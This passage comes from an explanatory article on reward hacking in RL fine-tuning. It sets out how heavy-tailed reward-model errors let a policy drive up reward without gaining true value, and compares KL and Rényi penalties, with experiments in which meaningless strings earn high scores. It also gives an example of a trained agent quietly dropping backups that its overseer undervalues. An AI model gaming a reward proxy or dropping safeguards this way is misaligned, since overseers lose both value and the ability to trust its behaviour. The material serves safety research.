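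If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice, and some kinds of dependence can prevent any gain in true value even when the errors are light-tailed.

They also note that their proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still allow true value to rise. But they expect true value to end up close to where it began if developers hold the divergence fixed, as some do.

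Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produced heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings had a heavy tail, but its scores for the chat model's texts showed no sign of one.

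They also searched for text that would earn unusually high scores. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 while adding a KL divergence of 13.35, far too small a gain for the agent to justify that divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, so it couldn't rule out larger errors in the rest.

### Penalties that take the tail into account

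Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence. For an order a above 1, it is

ln(average of (P/Q)^a over the base model's outputs) / (a − 1)

As the order a approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. At higher orders, it penalizes an agent much more heavily for making a few rare outputs far more common. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

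Their guarantee covers heavy tails in which the chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. A power-law tail is heavier than any of these. The construction from Kwa and colleagues' proof shows what that means for α = 1.2. The table gives the penalty for raising the average reward by 10 units by making rewards above t more common, when the smallest reward is 1 unit:

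| Tail and penalty | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail, KL | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Power law, KL | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| Power law, Rényi of order 2 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Power law, Rényi of order 8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

An agent can escape the order-2 penalty almost as easily as the KL penalty. For a power law, the penalty works only if its order is above α/(α − 1), which is 6 when α is 1.2. If α is 1 or less, no order is high enough. A firm that slightly overestimated α could choose too low an order and wrongly believe it was protected.

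Because open reward models tend to look light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising the scores to a high power while keeping their signs and ranking. They trained a small language model on these scores and rated its outputs with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, these ratings rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

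In another test, the agent could earn very high scores with meaningless strings, and orders 2 and 4 again kept the two measures in closer agreement than KL did. This is encouraging, but the stronger reward model was only a proxy for true value and may have errors of its own. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) provides guarantees that assume light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed settings to future work.

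### Expressing the tail without rewarding its errors

The light tails of existing reward models may be less reassuring than they seem, because developers usually train these models on comparisons, which leave out the size of a loss. If a model's scores cannot represent a $40 million loss, they are unlikely to be off by $40 million.

A score in dollars can express such a loss, but it can also be wrong by enormous amounts, because the overseer multiplies a probability by a size and the errors multiply too. If both estimates for the research project's windfall are ten times too high, that term becomes $30 million instead of $300,000. Clipping the score removes the largest errors, but it also removes the overseer's information about rare outcomes. A strong Rényi penalty has a similar drawback, because it discourages the agent from pursuing rare high rewards whether they are mistakes or real windfalls.

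The firm can reduce this conflict by capping gains but not losses. Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards that are far too high, so a cap on gains is enough to stop average reward from growing without limit. An exaggerated loss only lowers the score, which may make the agent too cautious but cannot earn it a huge reward. Ideas with real windfalls above the cap can then compete for the trial budget, where the firm loses no more than the cost of the trial if an idea is overrated.

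None of this helps with a loss the overseer has overlooked. Skipping the backup scores only $10,000, well below any sensible cap, and looks like an ordinary saving. To find such cases, the firm can compare the agent's plans before and after training and have engineers test the effect of every precaution that has become less common. In this example, they would find that the agent had stopped making backups.
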